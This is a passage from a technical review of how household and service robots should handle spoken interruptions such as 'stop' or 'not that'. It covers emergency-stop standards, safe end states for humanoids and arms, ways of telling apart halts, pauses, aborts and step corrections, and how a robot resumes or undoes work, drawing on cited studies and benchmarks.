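The European Union listed the 2025 edition of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers of industrial robots can use it to show that they meet EU safety requirements. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes household, service and healthcare robots, as well as machines that lift people. Designers of those robots can still use its distinction between types of stop.

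A voice command almost certainly can't serve as the required emergency stop. ISO 13850's definition doesn't explicitly rule out speech, but speaking to a microphone is not manual actuation. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) also says that the control must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible. It rejects pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as emergency stops, although machines can use them for other protection. It also rejects a button with a hinged flap, because the flap can stay open and leave the stop unavailable. A microphone is harder to defend than that button, because a running tap or a hand over someone's mouth can make a spoken stop unavailable too.

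North American standards support the same conclusion. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* lists push buttons, pull cords and foot pedals among the accepted emergency-stop devices.

By these criteria, the spoken stop that Sangchai and colleagues call an emergency stop isn't one, and saying "OKAY" to release it isn't a manual reset. It would also be difficult to give a speech detector a performance level, because those levels measure how often a control system fails dangerously, and a detector can miss a quiet "stop" even when every component is working as designed.

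These rules are difficult for people who can't press a button, some of whom may need a spoken stop more than anyone else. A user of a wheelchair-mounted arm might be able to use a foot pedal or a specially placed switch, and a caregiver could carry a wireless button. If neither is always practical, a spoken stop is still worth having, but the robot also needs strict limits on its speed and force so that it remains safe when the spoken stop fails.

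### When freezing is dangerous

A provisional stop needs to end in a safe state, and sometimes the robot has to move a little to reach one. If someone says "stop" while a robot is pouring wine, for example, the robot should bring the bottle upright before holding still, because wine will keep flowing if it freezes with the bottle tilted.

| Situation | Why freezing is dangerous | Safer end state | What the designer sets in advance |
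|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid is in mid-step | It may fall on someone | Balanced on both feet | Stop commands go through the balance controller, which keeps its power |
| A hot pan is above a person | The contents may spill on them | The pan is level on a heatproof surface away from people | A retreat route from each part of the path, with limits on tilt and braking |
| A patient is half lifted | They hang without proper support | The patient rests on the bed or chair | A slow lowering movement, and brakes that hold their weight if the power fails |
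| A gripper has closed on a finger | It keeps squeezing | The gripper is open far enough to free the finger, and the arm is still | A limit on grip force, and sensor readings that trigger the release |

One rule for every "stop" won't work, because a gripper should stay closed around a wine glass but open if it has closed on a finger, and the person may shout the same word in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to use touch or force sensors, or compare the width of its grip with the width of the object it expected to hold. These checks can be wrong, so the designer should also keep the grip too weak to cause serious injury.

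ISO 13850 allows for such cases. An emergency stop may include reversing a movement, and parts such as magnetic clamps may need to keep their power so that they don't drop what they hold. Cutting the power can also leave someone trapped if the brakes lock the arm against them. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a robot with two kinds of stop. A software stop makes the arms hold their position, and helpers can then press buttons on the arms to move them by hand. A hardware stop on the robot cuts the battery power, shutting down the whole system. The software stop would probably be more useful for freeing a trapped hand, as long as the software still works.

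Retreating with the hot pan can also be dangerous, because somebody may have said "stop" after seeing a child on the retreat route. The robot should retreat only if its sensors show that the route is clear, and otherwise hold the pan as level as possible. A better solution is to plan a path that never takes a hot pan over a person, such as one around the table, even if it takes longer.

A patient lift can usually stop safely for a moment, since holding the patient steady for a second is safer than moving them in the wrong direction. However, it can't wait indefinitely for a clear command. If the patient was almost in the chair, finishing the transfer may be safest, but if they have just left the bed, the robot should probably lower them back onto it. A caregiver should be able to choose the direction, and to lower the patient by hand if the power fails.

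### Humanoids that need power to stay upright

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop many machines, but it can make a walking humanoid fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Traditional safety engineering assumes that a machine is safe once it has no power, whereas a humanoid needs working motors, sensors and software to stay upright.

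Researchers at Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. If a person crossed a light curtain or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a wireless command for the robot to stop and stand still. The robot could move again only after someone acknowledged the stop on a control panel.

The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest after receiving the command. The time depends partly on whether both feet are on the ground. If they are, the robot can slow down quickly, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can knock it over. The team tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop but doesn't claim that it meets the definition.

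Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds from detecting the person to standing still, assuming a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay the system permits before it declares the connection lost, their figures add up to about 1.27 seconds. This fits their tests of a lost connection, in which the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and didn't fall in any of the 12 trials.

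With these times, the robot needs a lot of space around it. Engineers normally assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, someone could cover 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds and about 2 metres in 1.27 seconds. Either distance is longer than the short side of the test area, and the robot may be walking towards the person as well. A spoken stop takes longer still, because the person has to say the word and the robot has to recognise it.

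Nobody knows how often the balance software fails. Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain and the safety controller with established methods, but not the manufacturer's walking software or the ordinary computer on the robot, so they don't claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level.

Falls matter more as humanoids get heavier. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026 describes models that weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). A safety engineer told the newspaper a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but few of these robots work close to people yet.

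Neura Robotics' 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault. If it can't, its founder says, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling outwards. That would presumably reduce the area in which it could hurt someone, though a child holding its leg would still be in danger. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down, so they don't need to balance. For a robot that only has to clear tables on a flat floor, wheels seem safer.

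An ISO panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it by mid-2028. Until then, designers have to justify their own choice of safe end states. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Choosing the end state before the movement starts

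A robot that has just heard "stop" has no time to ask a language model whether its current position is safe. The planner should choose a safe end state before each movement begins and store it where the arm's controller can read it directly. For each part of the movement, the stored entry would contain:

1. the state in which the robot should come to rest, including what the gripper should do;
2. any movement it may make to get there, with limits on speed and force;
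3. the sensor readings that must show the way is clear;
4. what to do if the way is blocked or a sensor fails;
5. what happens if the power goes off.

For the wine glass, the entry could be: slow down along the planned path, keep the gripper closed, and hold still. Once the gripper begins to release the glass over the tray, the entry would depend on how the glass is standing. If it is already standing firmly, the gripper can stay partly open and the arm can stop. If it is still tilted, the gripper should hold on to it.

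If the planner can't find a safe end state for some part of a movement, the robot shouldn't start that movement. It may be able to take another route, wait until people have moved away, or ask someone to carry the hot pan.

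## Deciding which of the four was meant

After a provisional stop, the robot has time to work out what the person wants. *ExpressMM* describes how an earlier service robot, CoBot, did this. When someone stopped it and spoke, its software classified the request as a question about the current task, a cancellation or a new task, and then rearranged its task list.

### Clues to the reading

| Clue | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
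|---|---|---|
| The words that follow | "The other one" suggests a step correction, and "we're still eating" a pause | A frightened person may say nothing more |
| Time since the last action began | An objection just after the arm changes direction may be about the new action | People take time to react, so they may mean the previous action |
| What the gripper was touching | "Not that" as the gripper closes on a glass probably refers to the glass | The person may object to the grip or the destination |
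| Loudness and pitch | A sudden shout suggests danger, and so a halt | People also shout over a running tap |
| Gaze and gesture | Pointing at the bread basket suggests a step correction, and a raised palm a halt or pause | The person may have their hands full or be looking at something else |

The words that follow are probably the best clue. In the SCOUT recordings, much of the evidence for what "stop" meant came from the operator's next sentence. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compared a language model with a keyword-matching program in 90 spoken trials with a care robot. When people revised their request over several turns, the language model succeeded in 90% of trials and the keyword program in 46.7%. Both did well on explicit commands. The trials used only nine instructions, repeated ten times each,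 so the result may not carry over to less predictable phrases.

To use this clue, the robot has to let the person finish before it asks anything, because "no, not that" may continue with "the basket". The robot should follow the same rule as *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of spoken language models, which requires a model to stop talking when the user interrupts and stay silent until the user has finished.

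Timing and touch matter because the same sentence can call for different responses at different points in a task. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their written test of household robots by including pairs of episodes with nearly identical requests, one about the place where the robot is already working and one about somewhere else. A system that ignores what the robot is doing must get one of each pair wrong.

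A shout makes it more likely that the person meant a halt, but doesn't prove it. Suppose that, before considering tone, the robot gives a halt a 10% chance and a step correction 90%. If people shout in 80% of halts and 10% of corrections, a shout raises the chance of a halt to 47%. These figures are invented, and a team would need recordings of people interrupting a moving robot to get real ones. It would also be safer not to treat a calm voice as evidence against a halt, because someone may say "stop" quietly to avoid startling a child.

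If the robot isn't sure what a pointing finger means, it can ask. It should also compare the gesture with the words, since someone who says "not that" while pointing at the basket could be rejecting the basket or asking for it instead.

### Interruptions typed in the middle of a task

Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, tested how well language models use some of these clues. Their virtual robot could pick up and place objects, open cupboards and operate switches in a simulated home. Four of these researchers typed requests for jobs such as making coffee and washing dishes, and deliberately interrupted the robot. The program paused after every action so the user could let the robot continue or type something new.

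During this stage, GPT-4.1 turned each request into a list of actions, and the user corrected any mistakes. The team also checked about a quarter of the examples by hand. This produced 484 typed requests with correct answers.

The team then tested gpt-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a robot. The input to each model included the request, the old plan with the status of every step, the objects under discussion, what the robot was holding, and ten similar requests with their correct answers. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right actions and objects, so picking up the wrong one of two potatoes was an error.

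| When the user typed the request | Requests | gpt-5-mini correct | Qwen3-4B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with no earlier plan | 74 | 57.5% | 61.6% |
| After the robot had finished successfully | 246 | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| After the last step of a plan had failed | 37 | 78.4% | 59.5% |
| Before the first step of a new plan | 50 | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Between steps, after a success (an interruption) | 39 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
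| Between steps, after a failure | 38 | 42.4% | 30.3% |

Both models interpreted only half of the interruptions correctly, compared with almost three quarters of new commands given after a success. In the paper's sample conversation, the robot had carried an egg to the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1 correctly identified the egg and the pot, but its plan told the robot to pick up the egg it was already holding.

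At first, to have the robot wash a dirty cup and then go on making coffee, a model had to write out all the remaining coffee steps. The team then added a "continue the old plan" option, which ordinary software expanded into those steps. On interruptions, this raised gpt-5-mini's score from 23.7% to 50.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 21.1% to 50.0%. Many of the earlier failures were therefore mistakes in copying out the plan, and the model may have interpreted the person correctly.

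Over all the requests, gpt-5-mini did slightly better with five similar examples (67.2%) than with forty random ones from the same category (65.7%). A team building a table-clearing robot could therefore benefit from storing real interruptions, along with what the robot was doing at the time, and retrieving the closest matches as examples.

These results are a weak guide to how often a robot would misinterpret people at a dinner table. The percentages for interruptions correspond to 19 correct answers out of 38, although the team collected 39 interruptions. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The users were researchers who knew the system. They typed and could interrupt only between actions, so nobody had to react to a moving arm. The exact-match rule also rejects some reasonable plans, and gpt-5-mini scored only 88.2% even when the team put the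 correct answer among the examples.

The robot had no action for stopping, pausing or giving up a task, so the models never had to choose among the four readings. The results are mainly about step corrections and additions to the plan.

Stoyanchev and colleagues avoided very large models, which they considered impractical for a system that must interpret every remark. A provisional stop weakens that objection, because once the arm is still, the robot can wait an extra second or two for a better answer.

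Larger models did much better in the test by Zhang and colleagues. In each of 120 written episodes, a household robot received a new request mid-task and had to choose whether to merge it into the plan, save it for later, deal with it at once or ask a question. Without the team's planner, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) chose correctly in 43.3% of episodes, the 8-billion version in 59.2% and the 32-billion version in 87.5%. With the planner, the largest model reached 91.6%.

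The test may somewhat overstate the planner's advantage, because the correct answers follow the same rules as the planner. It also consists mostly of new tasks, and only 12 episodes required the robot to put something else first. A model that fits in an extra errand at the right time could still fail to distinguish a halt from a pause. However, the steep improvement with model size suggests that the 50% result reflects the small models of the time more than a lasting limit.

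### When to ask

With the 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' planner made 31 errors, most of which led to a question instead of a wrong action, which is the better kind of error for a robot near people. But models don't always recognise when they need to ask. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Targeted questions brought the results closer to what people wanted, though the paper leaves moving robots to future work.

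Designers can give the robot the option of asking what the person meant. The planner in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) must decide whether to execute, clarify or reject each instruction. When interrupted, the robot should ask only if the answer would change what it does next. If the only plausible readings are a halt and a pause, it can stay still in either case until someone releases it.

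The harder problem is deciding which readings are still plausible. A language model can score each reading, but as with a keyword detector, the score may not match the chance that the reading is right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

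For interruptions, the method would work as follows.

1. The team collects *N* interruptions and establishes which reading each person intended.
2. The model scores the four readings and "something else" for every interruption, and the scores add up to 1.
3. For each interruption, the team subtracts the score of the correct reading from 1. A large result means that the model gave the truth a low score.
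4. The team chooses an acceptable error rate *ε* and sorts these results from smallest to largest. It takes the result in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and calls it *q*.
5. When someone interrupts the robot, it keeps every reading with a score of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one reading remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks.

Suppose a team records 99 interruptions at dinner tables and accepts a 10% error rate. It needs the result in position 90, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that result is 0.85, the robot keeps every reading that scores at least 0.15. The scores below are invented.

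| Interruption | Halt | Pause | Abort | Step correction | Something else | Readings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, not that" | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 | Abort, step correction |
| "No, not that, the basket" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | Step correction |
| "No!" with a hand near the arm | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 | Halt, pause, step correction |

After "no, not that", the robot asks whether to leave only the wine glass or stop clearing the table altogether. If the person adds "the basket", the robot can put the glass back and take the basket without asking. After the shouted "no!", it has to stay still, because it has not ruled out that the person meant "stop".

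A stricter error rate makes the robot ask more questions. At 1%, the team must use the 99th result, the largest. If that is 0.94, the robot keeps every reading that scores at least 0.06, and all four remain after a plain "no, not that". The team can't go below 1% with 99 examples, and would need 999 to reach 0.1%.

The guarantee holds only on average across all interruptions, which is a serious weakness for this use. If one interruption in 20 is a halt, the robot could leave out the correct reading every time someone wants a halt and still include it for 95% of all interruptions. The team can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each reading. An error rate of 1% for halts would require at least 99 recorded halts, which are hard to collect safely.

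The guarantee also depends on the recorded interruptions resembling the ones the robot will meet. If the team records calm adults in a laboratory, the guarantee won't hold for frightened children in a kitchen. Ren and colleagues add that people must answer the robot's questions faithfully, the model must describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. Labeling their 400 examples for single decisions took about an hour and a half.

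In 50 trials of KnowNo, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the model knew only in part. It completed 74% of the trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. People might tolerate this many questions better after an interruption, when they are already paying attention to the robot, than during ordinary work.

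The guarantee still holds with a weaker model if the team recalibrates the threshold. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was biased towards certain answer letters, so the robot asked more often to compensate. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets so that the robot has to ask less.

Sun and colleagues point out that KnowNo does not account for vagueness. After "wait a bit", the method might correctly narrow the options to pausing but still not indicate that the length of the pause is unspecified.

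### Wording the question

A good question again names the choices, here the readings the robot has not ruled out. Its wording should not assume an answer or let people answer by accident.

| What the robot needs to know | Better wording | Worse wording | Problem with the worse wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or step correction? | "Put this glass back and carry on, or finish here?" | "What would you like me to do?" | The person has to explain everything again |
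| Pause or abort? | "Carry on later, or finish here?" | "Are you done?" | "Yes" could mean done eating or done with the robot |
| Halt or step correction? | "I'm staying here. Say 'put it back' when it's clear." | "Can I move?" | A "yeah" meant for another guest could start the arm |
| Does "not that" cover both glasses? | "Leave just this glass, or both?" | "Which one shall I take instead?" | The person may not want the robot to take either |

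The last question in the table is also bad because asking which glass to take implies that the robot is willing to take one. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, studied this effect with commands that a robot should refuse. In their example, someone tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. If the person chooses Alice and the robot refuses, that refusal doesn't rule out punching Bob.

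Jackson and Williams explain this with the common assumption that people ask only for information they need. If the robot would refuse either way, it has no reason to ask which student the person means, so when it does ask, listeners assume that the answer matters.

In one study, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a man asks a robot to steal a cash box. In one video, the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the robot ask the question rated it as more likely to consider the theft permissible, and the evidence for this difference was extremely strong. They also considered the theft somewhat more permissible themselves, though the evidence for that was weaker.

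The experiment compared a question with an explicit refusal, so part of the difference may come from the robot stating the rule. The video also ended before the robot could refuse to steal a particular box, and nobody in the study interrupted a robot or stood near a moving arm. Still, someone who says "no, not that" and hears "Which glass, then?" will probably think the robot intends to carry on.

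Jackson and Williams have the robot simulate each interpretation before it speaks. The robot asks only about actions that are both allowed and possible. If only one remains, it states its assumption and acts, and if none remain, it explains why. After an interruption, the robot could similarly check whether the space where the glass stood is still free before offering to put it back. It should never use such a check to rule out a halt, because someone may have seen a danger that the robot's sensors missed.

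Stating an assumption and acting on it immediately is risky after an interruption. Jackson and Williams chose this approach because asking for confirmation would slow people down, but they accept that confirmation may be better when a mistake would be very serious. Moving a robot's arm when someone wanted it to stop is one such mistake.

### Staying still until someone answers

The robot should stay stopped while it asks. If it asks "Put this glass back and carry on, or finish here?" while still moving towards the sink, it appears to have already decided. The person then has to answer and stop the robot again while the arm keeps moving.

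The arm's controller has to reject movement commands until the robot has chosen a reading, because the vision-language-action model can't be relied on to keep the arm still. Jang and colleagues didn't test models that were already moving a robot, but *DeRail* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers trained a model on the instruction "remain still", then switched to that instruction in the middle of a task. The model often kept moving, especially when the camera images showed the gripper close to an object. At a dinner table, that is when someone is likely to say "not that".

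If nobody answers, the robot should not treat silence as permission. The person may be helping a child, may not have heard the question, or may be unable to speak. The robot can wait a few seconds and ask once more in a different way, such as "Should I put this glass back?" If there is still no answer, it should treat the interruption as a halt and stay still until someone releases it. A light or a short message can show that it is waiting. If it can't hold its position safely for long, it should move only to the safe end state that the planner chose beforehand, and only if the way is clear.

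The same rule applies to false positives. If a voice on television stops the robot, the robot will wait for an answer that nobody knows they need to give. That wastes time, but anyone who notices the light can send the robot back to work.

Stopping correctly is only part of the job. *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives the example of a caller who interrupts an explanation to say "Actually, it was my work address, not home." The agent has to stop talking, recognise the correction, use it, avoid repeating itself and continue from the right place. *IHBench* treats a failure to stop as annoying but recoverable, and a failure to use the correction as much worse. For a robot arm near a person, failing to stop is usually the more serious error.

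### Reserved words

A team could avoid much of this guesswork by giving each meaning its own word. Military pilots do something similar in training flights. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) sets out two calls for stopping a mock fight.

| | "Knock it off" | "Terminate" |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The whole exercise | The manoeuvring with one aircraft or in one part of the exercise |
| When to use it | When safety is a factor, or when the exercise has met its aims or can't meet them | When safety is not a factor, for example after a local fight has met its aims |
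| How pilots reply | Each confirms in turn | In a large exercise, they don't have to confirm by radio |
| What happens next | The aircraft separate and go to a safe altitude, and the exercise resumes only after verbal clearance | The aircraft affected separate and go to a safe altitude |

Neither call exactly matches any of the four readings. "Knock it off" resembles a halt because nobody may resume without clearance, but an aircraft can't freeze in mid-air. The calls mainly specify how much of the exercise to stop. A robot could likewise accept one word for stopping the current step and another for stopping the whole task.

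The manual also forbids people who imitate radio messages as part of an exercise from using "knock it off" or other safety terms as a trick. A household can't enforce a rule like that on its guests or its television.

Even trained users don't always distinguish between stop commands in the same way. Navy Flight Manuals' *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate* tells pilots to call "knock it off" as they approach the boundary of their training area, while the Air Force manual lists crossing a boundary under "terminate". Because "knock it off" can also mean that an exercise has met its aims, pilots can't tell from the words alone whether anyone is in danger.

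Reserved words could work well in a factory or hospital where everyone who enters has practised them. At a dinner table, they have the same weakness as a wake word. A guest won't know them, a child may forget them, and a frightened person will probably shout something else.

The robot can still accept reserved words as a shortcut. If a family member says "freeze", the robot can halt without asking a question. If a guest says "stop", it can stop provisionally and look for other clues. Only releasing a halt should require a special phrase.

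Robots could also confirm a call, as the pilots do. If the robot says "leaving this glass" and then waits a moment before moving, the person can correct a misreading in time.

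## Resuming, aborting or correcting one step

Once the robot has chosen an interpretation, it has to act on it from wherever the provisional stop left the arm. Suppose the arm is holding the wine glass above the tablecloth, the plates are in the sink, and everything else is still on the table.

| Reading | What the robot saves | Motion it may make | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The same as for a pause, in case the task resumes | None, except to reach the safe end state chosen beforehand | An explicit release |
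| Pause | Finished and remaining steps, what the gripper holds, and where that object came from | Putting the glass down, if the wait is long and the way is clear | A signal from the person, or a condition the robot can check |
| Abort | The abandoned plan, for a few minutes | Putting the glass on a stable surface, letting go and moving clear | The arm is empty and at rest |
| Step correction | The rest of the plan, and what the person rejected | Undoing the wrong step and doing the corrected one | The robot finishes the corrected step and starts the next |

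Designers could easily forget to save where the object came from. Once the robot has lifted the glass, its cameras no longer show where the glass stood, so it should record the position before each grasp.

An abort doesn't undo finished work. If the person says "that's enough clearing", the plates already in the sink stay there. The robot should keep the abandoned plan for a few minutes, because it may have misread a step correction as an abort. If the person then says "no, I only meant the glass", the robot can restore the plan without asking the person to repeat the whole task.

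### Releasing a halt and ending a pause

Someone who calls a halt has often seen something that the robot missed. If the robot decided for itself when the danger was over, it would be relying on the same sensors that missed the danger. It therefore needs an explicit release from a person before it resumes.

The robot can resume without a signal from a person if it was given a reason for the pause that it can check, such as someone reaching for the salt. It should first check that the person's hand has stayed away for a couple of seconds, because someone who takes the salt usually puts it back. It should also say that it is about to move. A bare "wait" gives the robot no condition to check, so it needs a signal from a person before it resumes.

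A release should permit movement without immediately causing it, just as resetting an emergency stop does. The robot could say "putting this glass back" and wait a moment before moving. Shi and colleagues have a similar signal for ordinary corrections. After their robot obeys "leave it alone", the user can tell it to return to the previous command.

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but fewer people should be able to let it resume. The best person to do so is whoever stopped it, since they know what they saw. A guest at the other end of the table who says "carry on" may not have noticed the child's hand that prompted the stop, and in a noisy room the robot may not be able to tell the two people's voices apart. A resume button on the base of the arm helps because whoever presses it has to come close enough to look.

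If two people have each called a halt, the safest rule is for the robot to resume only after both have released it. Maintenance crews do this with padlocks. Each worker puts their own lock on the machine's power switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until every lock is off. The rule makes sense in a workshop but would be tedious at dinner. A person who uses a wheelchair-mounted arm should be able to release their own halts, by voice or with a switch, so they don't have to wait for a caregiver after every stop.

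### Resuming in a changed scene

By the time a pause ends, someone may have moved the second glass or put a hot dish in the arm's path, so the robot can't simply replay the rest of its old movement. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines resuming as keeping the record of finished tasks and looking for the next goal again from the current position. The robot doesn't need to return to where it was interrupted or reuse its old route.

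Their test uses simulated agents that find their way around homes. An agent works through a list of goals, receives a more urgent task, does it, and goes back to the list. The collection holds 80,417 such sequences, averaging almost ten short tasks each. In some sequences, a second interruption arrives during the first, and the agent then resumes the suspended tasks, starting with the most recent. If a robot clearing a table is asked to fetch a napkin, and on the way is asked to pick up a fork, it would pick up the fork, fetch the napkin, and then finish clearing the table.

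The test leaves out two difficulties that matter for a robot arm. The agent always finishes its current short task before switching, so nobody interrupts a movement. It also receives the next instruction again when it resumes, so it has to find the goal but doesn't have to remember it.

Resuming tasks in reverse order suits errands better than other interruptions. If the person says "finish here" while the robot is fetching the napkin, they probably don't want it to resume clearing the table afterwards. A halt should block every waiting task. Some tasks also go out of date, so if someone has already wiped up the spill, the robot should ask before fetching the napkin.

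*IHBench* provides evidence about remembering where a task stood, although it tests voice agents rather than robots. The agents follow fixed procedures, such as arranging a home inspection, in 45 synthetic conversations with 428 interruptions. A language model checked each response against two to four criteria, and a response passed only if it met them all. The table gives the range of pass rates for the 17 configurations of OpenAI and Google models.

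| What the user does | Cases | What the agent should do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "mm-hm" or similar | 60 | Continue the same sentence from where it broke off | 7–68% |
| Tries to hurry the agent | 84 | Skip the explanation and move on | 48–69% |
| Corrects an earlier detail | 25 | Use the new detail and carry on | 52–76% |
| Objects to a request | 105 | Offer an alternative | 64–75% |
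| Makes an unrelated request | 73 | Deal with it, then return to the procedure | 65–90% |
| Adds a detail or asks a question | 81 | Respond, then resume | 74–83% |

The models did worst after "mm-hm", which looks like the easiest case. Many started the sentence again, commented on the "mm-hm" or said something else. The Gemini 2.5 models passed 62% to 68% of these cases, but the newer Gemini 3 models passed only 13% to 32%. A table-clearing robot faces the same situation after a false positive, such as stopping its arm because a guest said "yeah" to someone else. It should then finish the movement it was making and not start the task again.

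In one example of a failed correction, an agent accepted that an email address had no hyphen but then never sent the summary it had been about to send. The robot would make the equivalent mistake if it put the wine glass back and left the cutlery on the table.

These pass rates are a poor estimate of how often a robot would lose its place. The conversations are synthetic and in English, and there were only 25 corrections. People agreed with the model's verdicts on 71% of the items they checked, about as often as they agreed with each other. A robot also has an advantage over a voice agent, because ordinary software can store the list of steps and the position along a path. The results are a good reason to use that software instead of relying on a language model's memory. Stoyanchev and colleagues' results support this, since their models did much better when they could choose "continue the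 old plan" instead of writing it out.

### Replacing part of an instruction

A correction to one step may arrive after the robot has already done part of the wrong thing. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that handles this when people change their own instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers told a wheeled robot to "retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then said "actually, use the Beta desk".

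1. The system looks for an editing term at the start or end of the new sentence. Its list has eleven, including "no", "wait", "sorry", "actually" and "I mean".
2. It checks that the new sentence shares some structure with the person's last one. This excludes "Wait for me to give you the block", where "wait" is part of an ordinary instruction.
3. It stops the current action and cancels the goal.
4. It substitutes the changed part by type. "The Beta desk" is a location, so it replaces "the Alpha desk", which is also a location. The block is an object and stays in the instruction.
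5. It compares the current state of the world with the new goal. It stores both as lists of facts, such as "the soda is on the plate".
6. It undoes whatever conflicts with the new goal. To do this, it turns each conflicting fact into its opposite, such as "the soda is not on the plate", and gives that to a planner as a goal.
7. Once the planner has achieved that, it makes a new plan for the corrected instruction.

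A second robot, an arm beside a conveyor belt, used the procedure to assemble meals. Only one of the two corrections it received required it to undo anything.

| | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Meal two: peanut butter, orange juice and grapes | Meal three: soda, fries and chicken |
| What the robot had handled so far | Peanut butter | Soda |
| What the person said | "Deliver a meal number two with fries instead of grapes" | "Deliver a meal number one instead" |
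| New goal | Peanut butter, orange juice and fries | Peaches, cereal and milk |
| Conflict with the new goal | None | The soda is on the plate |
| What the robot did | Kept the peanut butter and changed the rest of the plan | Took the soda off, then assembled meal one |

The comparison in step 5 saves work, because the robot doesn't have to take the peanut butter off the plate and put it back. But the undo goal in step 6, "the soda is not on the plate", is too vague for a dinner table because it doesn't specify where the soda should go. If the robot has put the wine glass on the tray by mistake, it could achieve "the glass is not on the tray" by leaving the glass at the edge of the worktop. The goal should instead be the position the robot saved before the grasp.

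The check in step 2 also causes trouble with interruptions. "Wait, that's mine" contains an editing term but has almost nothing in common with "clear the table", so the system would probably not treat it as a correction. If the check fails after the robot has stopped, the robot should consider other readings rather than treat the failure as permission to carry on.

Substitution can go wrong too. Thierauf and colleagues point out that "actually, use the Beta desk" doesn't work if the Beta desk holds a ball and no block. The speaker presumably wants the ball, but the system would look for a block. Similarly, if someone says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot has to change from hitting the screw to turning it.

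### How people understood the corrections

The robot demonstrations show that the procedure can work but not how often it does. To find out whether people interpret corrections the way the system does, Thierauf and colleagues asked 30 native English speakers 36 questions each in an online survey. Participants read short instructions and clicked on a picture to show which block, tool or place the instructor meant. When the system was given the same questions, its answers matched 997 of the participants' 1,080 choices, or 92%.

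| Type of question | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99% |
| Moving to a named place | 97% |
| Choosing a block | 95% |
| Moving in a direction | 79% |

The overall figure is somewhat inflated, because around ten of the questions contained no correction. The low score for directions is more informative. In one example, the instructor said "Move down" and then "Move up instead". The system treats the first movement as completed and undoes it, returning to the start before moving up. Someone could also take the correction to mean moving up from the new position, which might end back at the start. Thierauf and colleagues couldn't tell why some participants disagreed with the system, because the disagreements were too few and showed no clear pattern.

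The same ambiguity would arise if the arm had moved the glass 20 centimetres to the left and someone said "right instead". The robot could return the glass to where it started, which both interpretations require, and then ask whether to go further. The survey can't show how someone watching a real arm would interpret the phrase, because they might well interpret it differently from someone reading it beside a picture.

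### What the robot cannot undo

Thierauf and colleagues' method assumes that the robot can reverse its actions. They acknowledge that the robot can't repair something broken or take back something it has communicated. Many household actions are partly reversible, so the robot has to work out what it can still put right.

| What the robot has done | What it can undo | What it should do after a correction |
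|---|---|---|
| Put the glass on the tray | Everything | Return it to where it stood, if the spot is still free |
| Tipped the bread from its basket into the bin | The position of the basket | Bring back the basket and say that the bread has gone |
| Started pouring wine into the wrong glass | None of the wine already poured | Bring the bottle upright, then ask what to do with the glass |
| Told a guest that dinner is over | Nothing | Correct the statement aloud |

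Even when an action is reversible, undoing it takes another movement, and the robot could break something on the way. If the glass is already safely by the sink and within easy reach, the person may prefer to pick it up themselves. When the return route is crowded, the robot should offer to bring the glass back and not set off automatically.

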